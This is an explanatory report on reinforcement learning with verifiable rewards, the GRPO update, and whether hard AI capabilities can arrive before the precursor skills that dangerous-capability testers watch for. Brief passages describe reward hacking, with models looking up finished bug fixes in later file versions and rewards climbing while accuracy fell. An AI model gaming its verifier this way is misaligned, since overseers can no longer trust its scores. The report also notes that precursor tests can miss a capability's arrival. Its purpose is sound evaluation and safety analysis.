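# Domain-targeted reinforcement learning and capabilities that arrive out of order

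## Background: training on checkable tasks, and capabilities that arrive out of order

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. AI developers have relied on the method since 2024, at first for mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, and later for longer tasks that involve software tools. Skills trained this way improved quickly, while others, including some that most people would call easier, improved less or later.

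People who test AI models for dangerous abilities often look for simpler skills that they expect to appear first. If a developer can train a hard skill directly, the model may learn it while the simpler skills have barely improved, giving testers no warning.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and predicts how it continues. In pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a base model. A base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

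Training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model pairs of inputs and good outputs and adjust the weights until it produces similar outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an output without an example to copy, something scores it, and the weights shift towards outputs that score well. In the older form of RL for chatbots, the score came from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaced that second model with a verifier, a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may only compare a number with the known answer. *Tulu 3* also reported that scores rose on the kinds of task the model was trained on and held steady elsewhere, an early sign that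 the method could improve one skill at a time.

Most companies keep their training recipes private, so the clearest view of how training time is divided among the stages comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a model with 32 billion weights, which took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days and used about 5.5 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Post-training took the other nine days, including repeated trial runs. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RLVR. Although post-training was short, it is where developers have their most direct control over which skill to improve.

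### One training step on a programming task

Suppose the task is to repair a calendar program that gives wrong dates in leap years. The prompt is a description of the fault and a request to fix it. The RL environment supplies a copy of the program's files, an operating system, and tools for editing and running the code. The model then makes sixteen separate attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. In one, it rewrites the rule for February, and in another, it patches only the date mentioned in the prompt.

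Next the verifier runs unit tests, short programs that feed the calendar known dates and compare its output with the right answers. In early 2026 Barber and Denain gathered accounts of this kind of training from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build the environments. In the usual setup for bug repair, some tests failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. Suppose five of the sixteen attempts pass all the tests. The training procedure, which never shows the model a correct repair, adjusts the weights to make the words and commands in those five more probable and those in the other eleven less probable, then moves on to the next batch of tasks.

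Because the model learns by comparing its attempts at a task, it learns nothing when all sixteen fail and receive the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the current model already succeeds 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, along with a gradual spread of difficulty. If the model shows no trace of a skill, this kind of training has to start with easier versions of the same task. Whether it also needs easier skills of other kinds is disputed.

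A verifier rewards only what it checks, so a model can earn a high score without doing the job. Interviewees named this problem, called reward hacking, as their main worry about quality. In some bug-repair environments, for example, models could look up the finished fix in later versions of the same files. A rising score on a trained task is therefore weaker evidence of a new capability than it seems.

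Training steps have grown much larger. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 512 attempts per step. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes steps of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt. That is about 25,000 attempts per step, 49 times as many, and each attempt averages more than 100,000 tokens. The kind of attempt has also changed. According to *PaperSearchQA* (2026), much early RLVR used a single turn, in which the model answered once, without tools, and the verifier checked the answer. A verifier can also judge a whole sequence of actions, so the method can be used to train agents, which are models that take many actions using software tools.

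### From competition mathematics to office work

Willison (2025) dates the wave of RLVR models to September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI had used RL to train o1 to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

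The gains were uneven from the start. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o had scored about the same in physics (59.5%) as in biology (61.6%), while o1 scored 92.8% in physics and only 69.2% in biology. The biology figure is noisy, since under majority voting the finished o1 did worse there than its own preview version, but the gap is far too wide for noise to explain. Human raters preferred the preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, read the o1 results as showing the greatest benefit where answers are checkable. The results fit that reading, but they are not a controlled comparison, because OpenAI did not publish the mix of training tasks.

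DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL and was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the RL run. It scored 46.6% on a test of following explicit instructions. The released R1, which had further training stages that included ordinary conversation and writing, scored 83.3% on the same test. DeepSeek attributed R1-Zero's limited performance in writing and open-ended questions to the narrow focus of its training.

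Programming showed a similar split. R1 did very well in coding contests, but on benchmarks of real software repair it improved little over DeepSeek's earlier model V3. DeepSeek says it had not applied RL to repair tasks on a large scale because they take a long time to evaluate. Some of the lag may also come from repair being longer and messier work than a contest puzzle. DeepSeek still concluded from its results that the method could in time solve any task that a verifier can evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans". If that is right, when a model masters a task depends more on how easy the task is to check than on how hard people find it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a milder claim in December 2025, writing in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that models "spike" in capability near checkable domains.

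By then nearly every major lab had a model of this type, and the training had moved well beyond puzzles. Barber and Denain heard about training on simulated spreadsheets, copies of shopping and travel websites, and office workflows such as filing expense reports. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but do less to improve other skills. Xiaomi's 2026 training run mixed programming, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity in the same batches, and scores rose in all four areas. The larger of its two models went from 58.4 to 72.6 on a software engineering test.

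Results like Xiaomi's are evidence that RL can produce broad growth, rather than isolated spikes, when a developer trains a model in many areas together. They provide little evidence about transfer (a change in one domain caused by training in another), because each of the four areas had its own training tasks.

### Precursor skills and the order that testers assume

A harmless example is the ability to find the cheapest journey across a country by three trains, using printed timetables. A tester might say that a model has this ability once it solves half of a set of such problems, and that level is called a threshold. The tester might also expect a simpler skill, reading a departure time off a timetable, to come first, and set a threshold of 80% for it. Timetable reading is then a precursor skill, an easier skill whose appearance warns that the harder one may follow.

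Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, apply this scheme to dangerous capabilities. They define precursors strictly, as "but for" skills without which the harder act is impossible. They give the example of a burglar, who cannot empty a vault without being able to pick locks, and cannot pick locks without being able to hold the tools. Watching for precursors matters because safeguards take time to build, and a test that detects only the dangerous ability itself leaves no time to build them.

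Testers also have a statistical reason to expect skills to improve together, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything; release date alone explained about half the variation in the dominant factor. Several factors also predicted held-out scores slightly better than one did, at least under the linear methods that fitted best.

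More important here, a correlation between two skills across models doesn't show which arrives first. Even when two skills rise in perfect correlation, either can reach its threshold first, depending on where each skill started and where the tester set the thresholds.

### Uneven profile, diverging growth, order reversal

Discussions of "jagged" or "spiky" AI tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

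An *uneven profile* is a set of skill levels in one model at one time that differs from the human pattern. *Diverging growth* means that one skill improves faster than another over the same period, so detecting it takes at least two measurements of each skill. *Order reversal* means that a hard capability crosses its threshold before its presumed precursor crosses its own. Of the three, only order reversal completely defeats a test that relies on the precursor as a warning.

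The scores below are invented. They give the percentage of problems solved by three generations of a model and by a typical adult with ten minutes per problem.

| Skill | Threshold | Typical adult | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a departure time | 80 | 98 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Planning a three-train journey | 50 | 40 | 5 | 25 | 65 |

Generation 3 has an uneven profile, beating the adult at planning by 25 points and trailing at reading by 8. Growth was also uneven, with planning up 60 points and reading up 20. But the two skills still crossed their thresholds in the expected order, reading in generation 2 and planning in generation 3, so a tester watching timetables had a full generation's notice. If the reading scores had been 70, 74 and 78, planning would have crossed first, which would have been a reversal.

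Two of these verdicts depend on how the scores are analyzed. Diverging growth depends on the measure of improvement. Reading errors fell by two thirds, from 30% to 10%, while planning errors fell by 63%, from 95% to 35%, so reading improved slightly faster when measured by the proportion of errors removed. Order reversal depends on the thresholds. Raising the reading threshold to 95% would produce a reversal in the same table, with no change in any model. Anyone who picks thresholds after seeing the scores can therefore create or remove a reversal. The thresholds need to be chosen before seeing the scores and justified, for example by the level of reading that planning requires.

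### Easier for people, or part of the harder task

"Easier" has two meanings here, and a reversal signifies something different under each.

Timetable reading is a logical component of the planning task, since a three-train plan needs at least three correct readings. If a model reads correctly 78% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it gets three readings right in 0.78³ of cases, or about 47%. It could not reach the 50% threshold for planning, let alone 65%. So if a tester measured 78% on reading and 65% on planning, the most likely explanation lies in the testing or in the assumed link between the skills. The reading test may understate what the model can do, which is a failure of elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. The model may double-check its readings when a whole journey depends on them. Or it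 may plan without reading the timetable, for example by recalling the train times from pretraining, in which case reading was never a necessary component. In any of these cases, the tester's alarm did not go off before the planning capability arrived.

A small child can count the carriages in a photograph of a train, but planning a train journey doesn't require that skill. A model can therefore plan journeys superbly and still miscount carriages, and there is little reason to be surprised by this reversal of the human order of difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that leading systems succeeded at expert-level mathematics but still struggled with tasks such as counting objects in an image. Karpathy's explanation in *2025 LLM Year in Review* is that evolution tuned human brains for survival in a tribe, whereas developers tune language models to imitate text and collect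 rewards on puzzles. On that view, how easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how early models will learn it.

Many of the precursors in developers' own safety policies are neither clearly necessary for the later capability nor merely likely to appear before it. Pistillo and Stix observed in 2024 that the levels in those policies did not necessarily represent causally linked skills. At the time, for example, OpenAI counted an understanding of programming among the precursors of autonomous operation. A model presumably needs some grasp of programming to keep itself running unaided on rented computers. A tester would have to establish how much it needs, and whether a given coding test measures that much, before treating a low score as reassuring.

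## Theory: when rewarding one skill can raise it ahead of others

In the calendar example, training made the five successful repairs more likely and the eleven failures less likely. A formula sets the size of these changes and limits which skills this kind of training can raise. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used to train R1.

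### The GRPO update

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task. It turns each attempt's reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, into an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of the push that training gives to that attempt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states the rule:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update. Some other methods train a second network, typically as large as the model, to estimate the reward to expect from an attempt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so an attempt has a positive advantage only if it scores above that average.

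Suppose one of 64 attempts passes. The mean reward is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.016)/0.124, or about 7.9, and each failure gets −0.016/0.124, or about −0.13. If 32 of the 64 had passed, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. GRPO therefore gives a success this rare about eight times the weight of a success on a task that the model passes half the time, so a single chance success can change the model substantially.

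Under this formula, if all 64 attempts at a task fail or all 64 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), to avoid dividing by zero. DeepSeek's full formula has another term that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. That term can still change the weights, but it contains no information about which answers are right.

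The rule requires only a mix of passes and failures, regardless of how hard people find the task or what other skills the model has.

### The starting pass rate as a precursor

If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance that 64 independent attempts include at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴. At a pass rate of 2%, about what Barber and Denain's interviewees looked for, that chance is 73%. At 0.01%, it is 0.6%. Groups with fewer attempts are more likely to contain no pass. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that with eight attempts per task, 43% of groups provide no signal at a pass rate of 10%, and 66% provide none at 5%.

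A developer can keep sampling until a pass turns up, but this takes many attempts when passes are rare. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of attempts before a group contains both a pass and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. This is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 50 at 2%, and 10,000 at 0.01%.

So the starting pass rate is a kind of precursor. With a pass-or-fail reward and no other help, a model has to solve the hard task occasionally before training can make it solve the task reliably. A tester who measures only easier skills will miss this precursor, because it belongs to the hard task. A low pass rate is also hard to measure. At 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. A developer with 10,000 similar tasks and 64 attempts at each would expect about 64 of the groups to contain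 a success, and each of those successes would get the large weight worked out above. A model can therefore score zero on a test of a few hundred attempts even when a developer could already train the skill.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes the same point by defining "effective" support for a solution relative to a budget of attempts. No finite sample can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. This limit also applies to experiments that give base models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

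Training software often makes the bias against hard tasks worse. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and samples new tasks until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size discards hard tasks almost by design and steers training towards tasks of medium difficulty, so it makes more attempts at the hard ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that, on tasks the model usually fails, the filtering strengthens the average push away from wrong answers far more than the push towards right ones. A model can learn to avoid dozens of particular wrong answers without getting closer to a right one. By default, then, the method favours skills the model already partly has, so skills arrive in the familiar order from easy to hard unless a developer works against it.

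### Getting past an all-fail start

Developers do work against this, and the simplest way is to add easier versions of the same task. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path from the centre to a named tip. The success rate stayed at zero under plain RL and under three more elaborate methods. Two of these methods score each intermediate step by whether it changes the chance of eventual success, so they produced no usable scores because no attempt ever succeeded. Using stronger helper models to do the scoring produced usable scores, but the trained model still failed and often lapsed into repeating characters.

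Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five points. With plain RL, the model now learned the ten-branch problem too. Even easier networks did not have this effect. On networks with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. On networks whose branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Both habits solved the easy problems but were useless on the hard one. When all the sizes were combined in one training set, the model still learned the hard problem, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which easy version helps. A tester does have to know, because a high score on the wrong easy version would have been a false sign of progress toward the hard problem.

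Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain mathematically why training on a range of difficulties helps. They analyse a very simple transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that can already do each step perfectly but has to learn to chain steps together. If it trains only on chains beyond a critical length, the signal from a final pass-or-fail reward is exponentially weak at the start. If the training set also has shorter chains, the model learns those first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady when the lengths rise gradually, but if there are large gaps between them, the score on the longer chains stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with increasingly many digits.

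Partial rewards get around the condition differently, by scoring some failures higher than others. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI reward a programming attempt with the fraction of the requested checks it passes, so an attempt that meets 3 of 12 scores 0.25. The attempts in a group can then be ranked even when none succeeds completely. This suits software well because many failures are near misses. On DeepSWE, a benchmark for adding new features to existing programs, their model's median failed attempt before training passed 86% of the target tests.

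Training with partial credit can also stall. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights on puzzles from a factory-building game, rewritten in a programming language that the researchers invented. The model initially solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. Partial credit for each test case raised the score for about 100 steps, then the score stalled with complete solutions still below 0.01%. But when the researchers started with partial credit and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward, the model spent about 450 steps below 1% and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, complete solutions stayed at zero even with this warm-up.

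Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with a sequence of easier puzzles. An intermediate stage on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns, but a stage of similar difficulty on reading colours as binary numbers did not. An easier stage helps only if it shares a method with the target. Many of the easier skills in a general test suite won't, so they could stay flat while the target skill rises.

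Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning to raise a model's starting pass rate enough for RL to work. Qu found that small models that reliably performed every component of a synthetic task could still fail to improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, RL produced large gains. A low pass rate in one version of a model is therefore only weak evidence that the next version will lack the skill.

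### The argument that order survives

None of this yet shows that a hard skill can overtake its own components, and a short calculation suggests that it can't. It extends the calculation for three timetable readings to a task with n necessary steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. If errors are again independent and uncorrected, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ.

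| Chance of getting each step right | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising the per-step success rate p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises success on the ten-step task from 35% to 90%. A plot of the long task alone would show a jump, even though the component skills were already strong and improved by only nine points. A jump in a hard skill is therefore poor evidence that skills arrived out of order, unless someone also measured the components before the jump.

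By the same formula, a ten-step task reaches a 2% pass rate, enough to begin training, when each step succeeds about 68% of the time, and a 50% pass rate when each step succeeds about 93% of the time. For a fifty-step task, those figures are 92% and 98.6%. The component skills of a long task therefore look nearly mastered before training on the whole task can start, and all later improvement on the task comes as the component score rises by its last few points. A tester would have early warning of the hard skill but could not easily tell when it would arrive.

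Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a task will get many of its steps wrong, and this violates the formula's assumption that steps are independent. Suppose the average step accuracy is 90%, but the model gets every step right on half the tasks and only 80% of steps right on the other half. It then completes about 55% of ten-step tasks, where the formula predicts 35%. Error correction also violates the assumption. If a model with 90% step accuracy learns to notice half of its mistakes and retry those steps once, its effective accuracy rises to 94.5%, and the share of ten-step tasks it completes rises from about 35% to 57%. A test of single steps that allowed no retries would miss this improvement, because the model would still score 90%.

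The formula can also be too generous, as Qu's experiments show, because putting the steps together is a skill in itself.

Still, the main idea has some experimental support. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes a synthetic task that combines two skills, recalling memorised facts and using facts supplied in the prompt. After RL on the combined task, models with only one of the skills generalised little, while a model with both nearly doubled its performance. Other models, trained beforehand on examples of the combined task itself, started with the same score as the model with both skills but gained almost nothing from RL. So the starting pass rate isn't enough to predict how much a model will gain, because the gain also depends on the model's component skills.

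### The argument for reversal

The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, which is the assumption most likely to fail for most real tasks. A verifier usually checks a result, so GRPO reinforces any method that produces a passing result, not just the human method that the people who chose the precursor probably had in mind.

The three-train journey from the timetable example shows how this could happen. A person plans the trip by reading departure times and judging which connections look promising. A model with a programming tool can write a script that loads the timetable as a file, lists every combination of three trains and picks the cheapest. If RL rewards correct plans, it will reinforce writing such scripts. Because the script replaces both the reading and the judgment, planning could pass its 50% threshold while the model's own reading of a departure time, tested without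 tools, stayed below 80%. Sun and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they designed their experiment, and preferred programming puzzles partly because a model can solve many synthetic mathematics problems, such as finding the rank of a matrix, with a few lines of Python.

When a model solves a whole task but fails tests of the task's supposed components, Qu calls this a "diagnostic mismatch" and advises doubting the list of components, or the tests of them, before concluding anything about the model. That is sensible advice for a researcher studying how models learn. For a tester who relies on the component tests to warn of the hard skill, the worrying case is a model that really has found another way to do the task, because it has the hard skill despite failing those tests.

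Huang and colleagues assume in their proof that applying the steps in the wrong order, or repeating some, will almost never produce the right final answer, so a reward is good evidence that the model followed the intended route. Their easy-to-hard progression holds under that condition. The assumption is reasonable for a study of how chains of steps become learnable, but it leaves open what happens when several routes lead to the reward.

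Skills can also diverge because training does not consistently reinforce a skill that has no effect on what the verifier checks. Mehta and colleagues designed their reward around this problem. An attempt that meets all 12 new requirements but breaks one of 100 existing functions scores zero, because otherwise the model could earn reward for adding features while damaging existing ones. The checked skill itself may also fail to improve. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs with machine-checked proofs, starting from an average reward of 0.022 on held-out problems. Training reward rose quickly, but held-out results diverged from it, and the paper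 concludes that the rewards alone do not establish better verification ability. An apparent reversal in the order of skills therefore needs checking on fresh tasks.

The disagreement between the two arguments is over whether every method that can pass the verifier needs the precursor skill. If so, the model must have the precursor in some form before the hard skill can become reliable, though a badly designed test may fail to detect the precursor. If the model can learn even one method that doesn't need the precursor, the hard skill can become reliable first. Proving that no such method exists is very difficult for an open-ended task with tools, and easier for a narrow task without tools.

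### Karpathy's account of where skills spike

GRPO determines how a model learns from the tasks in its training set, but developers choose those tasks. In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, Karpathy argued that a model can practise a task well if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. He expected skills without these properties to lag, because they have to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation.

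By the following April, Karpathy had added the developers' motives. In a comment that Willison reposted, Karpathy attributed the rapid progress in coding both to its checkable rewards and to its value to business customers, which leads companies to put the largest part of their teams on it. A fuller version followed a talk at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia that month. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives what it calls a rough formula:

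capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

A language model drafted that summary from the talk and Karpathy's earlier writing, and Karpathy read and posted it. In the edited transcript, he puts the idea more loosely, as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Nobody has measured the four factors or shown that they multiply, so the formula is best read as a list of influences. Economic value probably works mostly by attracting training attention, in which case the formula counts it twice.

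GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy's explanation is that OpenAI had put a large amount of chess data into pretraining, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. If he is right, a developer can raise one skill ahead of others without any RL, just by choosing what the pretraining data covers.

On its own, the account predicts that growth in different skills will diverge. It predicts that a hard skill will arrive before its presumed precursor only if the hard skill scores well on the four factors, the precursor scores badly, and the model can do without the precursor.

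The account is also hard to disprove. Karpathy allows that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, by using a panel of language models as judges. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) does something similar, training a grading model to score open-ended answers from −5 to 5. If writing improves quickly, someone can always say that it had become verifiable. Explanations based on training attention have the same problem, because companies rarely publish their training mix and outsiders tend to infer the attention from the spike. Karpathy gives the example of models that used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" and no longer do, which either a targeted fix or general improvement could explain.

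A fair test would score the factors for each skill before looking at how well models perform it. The account would be weakened if a valuable skill that is easy to check, with plenty of data and heavy training, stayed flat through several generations of models. It would also be weakened if two equally checkable skills rose together when developers had trained only one of them, since that would suggest that broad transfer matters more than developers' attention. Current models write working code but are bad at simplifying a small program, and Karpathy suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough. If models caught up at simplifying code and their developers could show that they had never rewarded it, directly or through a grading model, the account would have missed something important.

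## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or strengthens existing ones

RLVR with a pass-or-fail reward has to start from successes that the model already produces occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether the training only helps a model find at the first attempt solutions that its base model would have found within a few hundred, or whether it can also lead the model to solve problems that the base model would practically never solve. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, testers can learn what a model is about to master by giving its base model many attempts at the hard task itself.

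### Measuring what a model can solve at all

The dispute is mostly about pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. With k at 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with k in the hundreds it shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all. Making exactly k attempts and noting whether one succeeded would give a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

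pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain no success. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible picks of five contain no success, so pass@5 is 78%.

Training can raise pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in 50% of attempts and a geometry problem in 1%. Its average chance of solving a problem is 25.5% with one attempt and 96% with 256. If training moves the two rates to 90% and 0.1%, the average rises to 45% with one attempt and falls to 61% with 256.

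Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k scores when k is large. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time but would score 64% on pass@1024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one attempt. On AIME, after removing problems that the model could sometimes guess without any working, they found sound reasoning for five of six clear cases. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to account for most of what the base models solved. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because passing a full set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible.

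### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and they also tested Llama 3.1 8B as a check from another model family. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the untrained versions caught up and then surpassed them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

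The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH set, and tested it on 821 others. All scores are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
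| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, single-attempt accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. By the end, at 128 problems per step, the model had trained on each problem about 29 times, so much of the later improvement was probably specific to those problems.

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, a trained model missed four that its starting version had solved and solved one that the starting version had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit of what RLVR can achieve. Five other RL algorithms gave much the same result as GRPO. The trained model still fell short of the base model when its outputs were made equally varied. By contrast, a model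 trained on written solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k).

Even if that conclusion is right, it is less reassuring about the order of skills than it seems. In the same run, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 34.5% to 76.3%, while pass@256 stayed near 96%. A tester using a threshold of 50% single-attempt accuracy would have seen the model cross it without learning to solve any new problems.

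### Prolonged training

Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the common criticism that researchers stop such runs after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore new methods.

NVIDIA researchers addressed this point in May 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list it among the optimistic results in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They note that the NVIDIA team reported solutions that sampling from the starting model could not reach, with the largest gains where that model was weakest. Sun and colleagues locate this expansion of abilities in two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

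*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the same team, describes the training method. The team started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions, and trained it further on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run took about 16,000 chip-hours, or three weeks on 32 chips. Long runs tend to fail because the model's outputs become too alike, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. To counter this, the team sampled more randomly and penalised drift from an earlier copy of the model, which they replaced with a recent copy whenever progress stalled.

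Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on the puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain was trivial, since the starting model had failed even simple arithmetic tasks because it put its answers in the wrong format. The model often made no meaningful progress in several harder puzzle categories, which Liu and colleagues attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. The scores are averages over single attempts, so they show that the model improved greatly but don't establish whether the starting model could have found the same solutions in several hundred attempts.

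### A skill that starts at zero

The clearest counterexample to a fixed limit is the factory-puzzle experiment in Sun and colleagues' DELTA benchmark, where a model went from solving no puzzles to solving nearly all of them. Before training, the model failed all 12,800 of its attempts at the 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below roughly 0.025%. It trained on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, using 48 puzzles per step and making 16 attempts at each.

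This result doesn't flatly contradict Yue and colleagues, because the model needed partial credit to start learning. The limit they measured seems specific to one reward scheme and one kind of problem set, and developers have several ways to avoid it.

### Combining skills that a model already has

A new ability may be a combination of existing ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that change strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a word and g might double its last letter, so that g(f("cat")) is "tacc". Their code, *RL Compositionality*, starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model first practises single functions with the definitions in the prompt, and memorises them through supervised training on its own correct answers. RL then begins, without the definitions in the prompt.

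The model became excellent at single functions after RL on them, but failed to combine them. When RL used simple combinations instead, the model could handle new combinations, including longer ones than any in training. This ability carried over to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills. Supervised training on the same data had none of these effects.

Others have since found similar results. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 functions and added ten ways of arranging their inputs. RL after supervised training again improved accuracy on combinations of several lengths. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue for the claim in their title, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using an artificial grammar for which they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. *Composition-RL* (2026) moved closer to ordinary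 training by chaining mathematics problems, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion.

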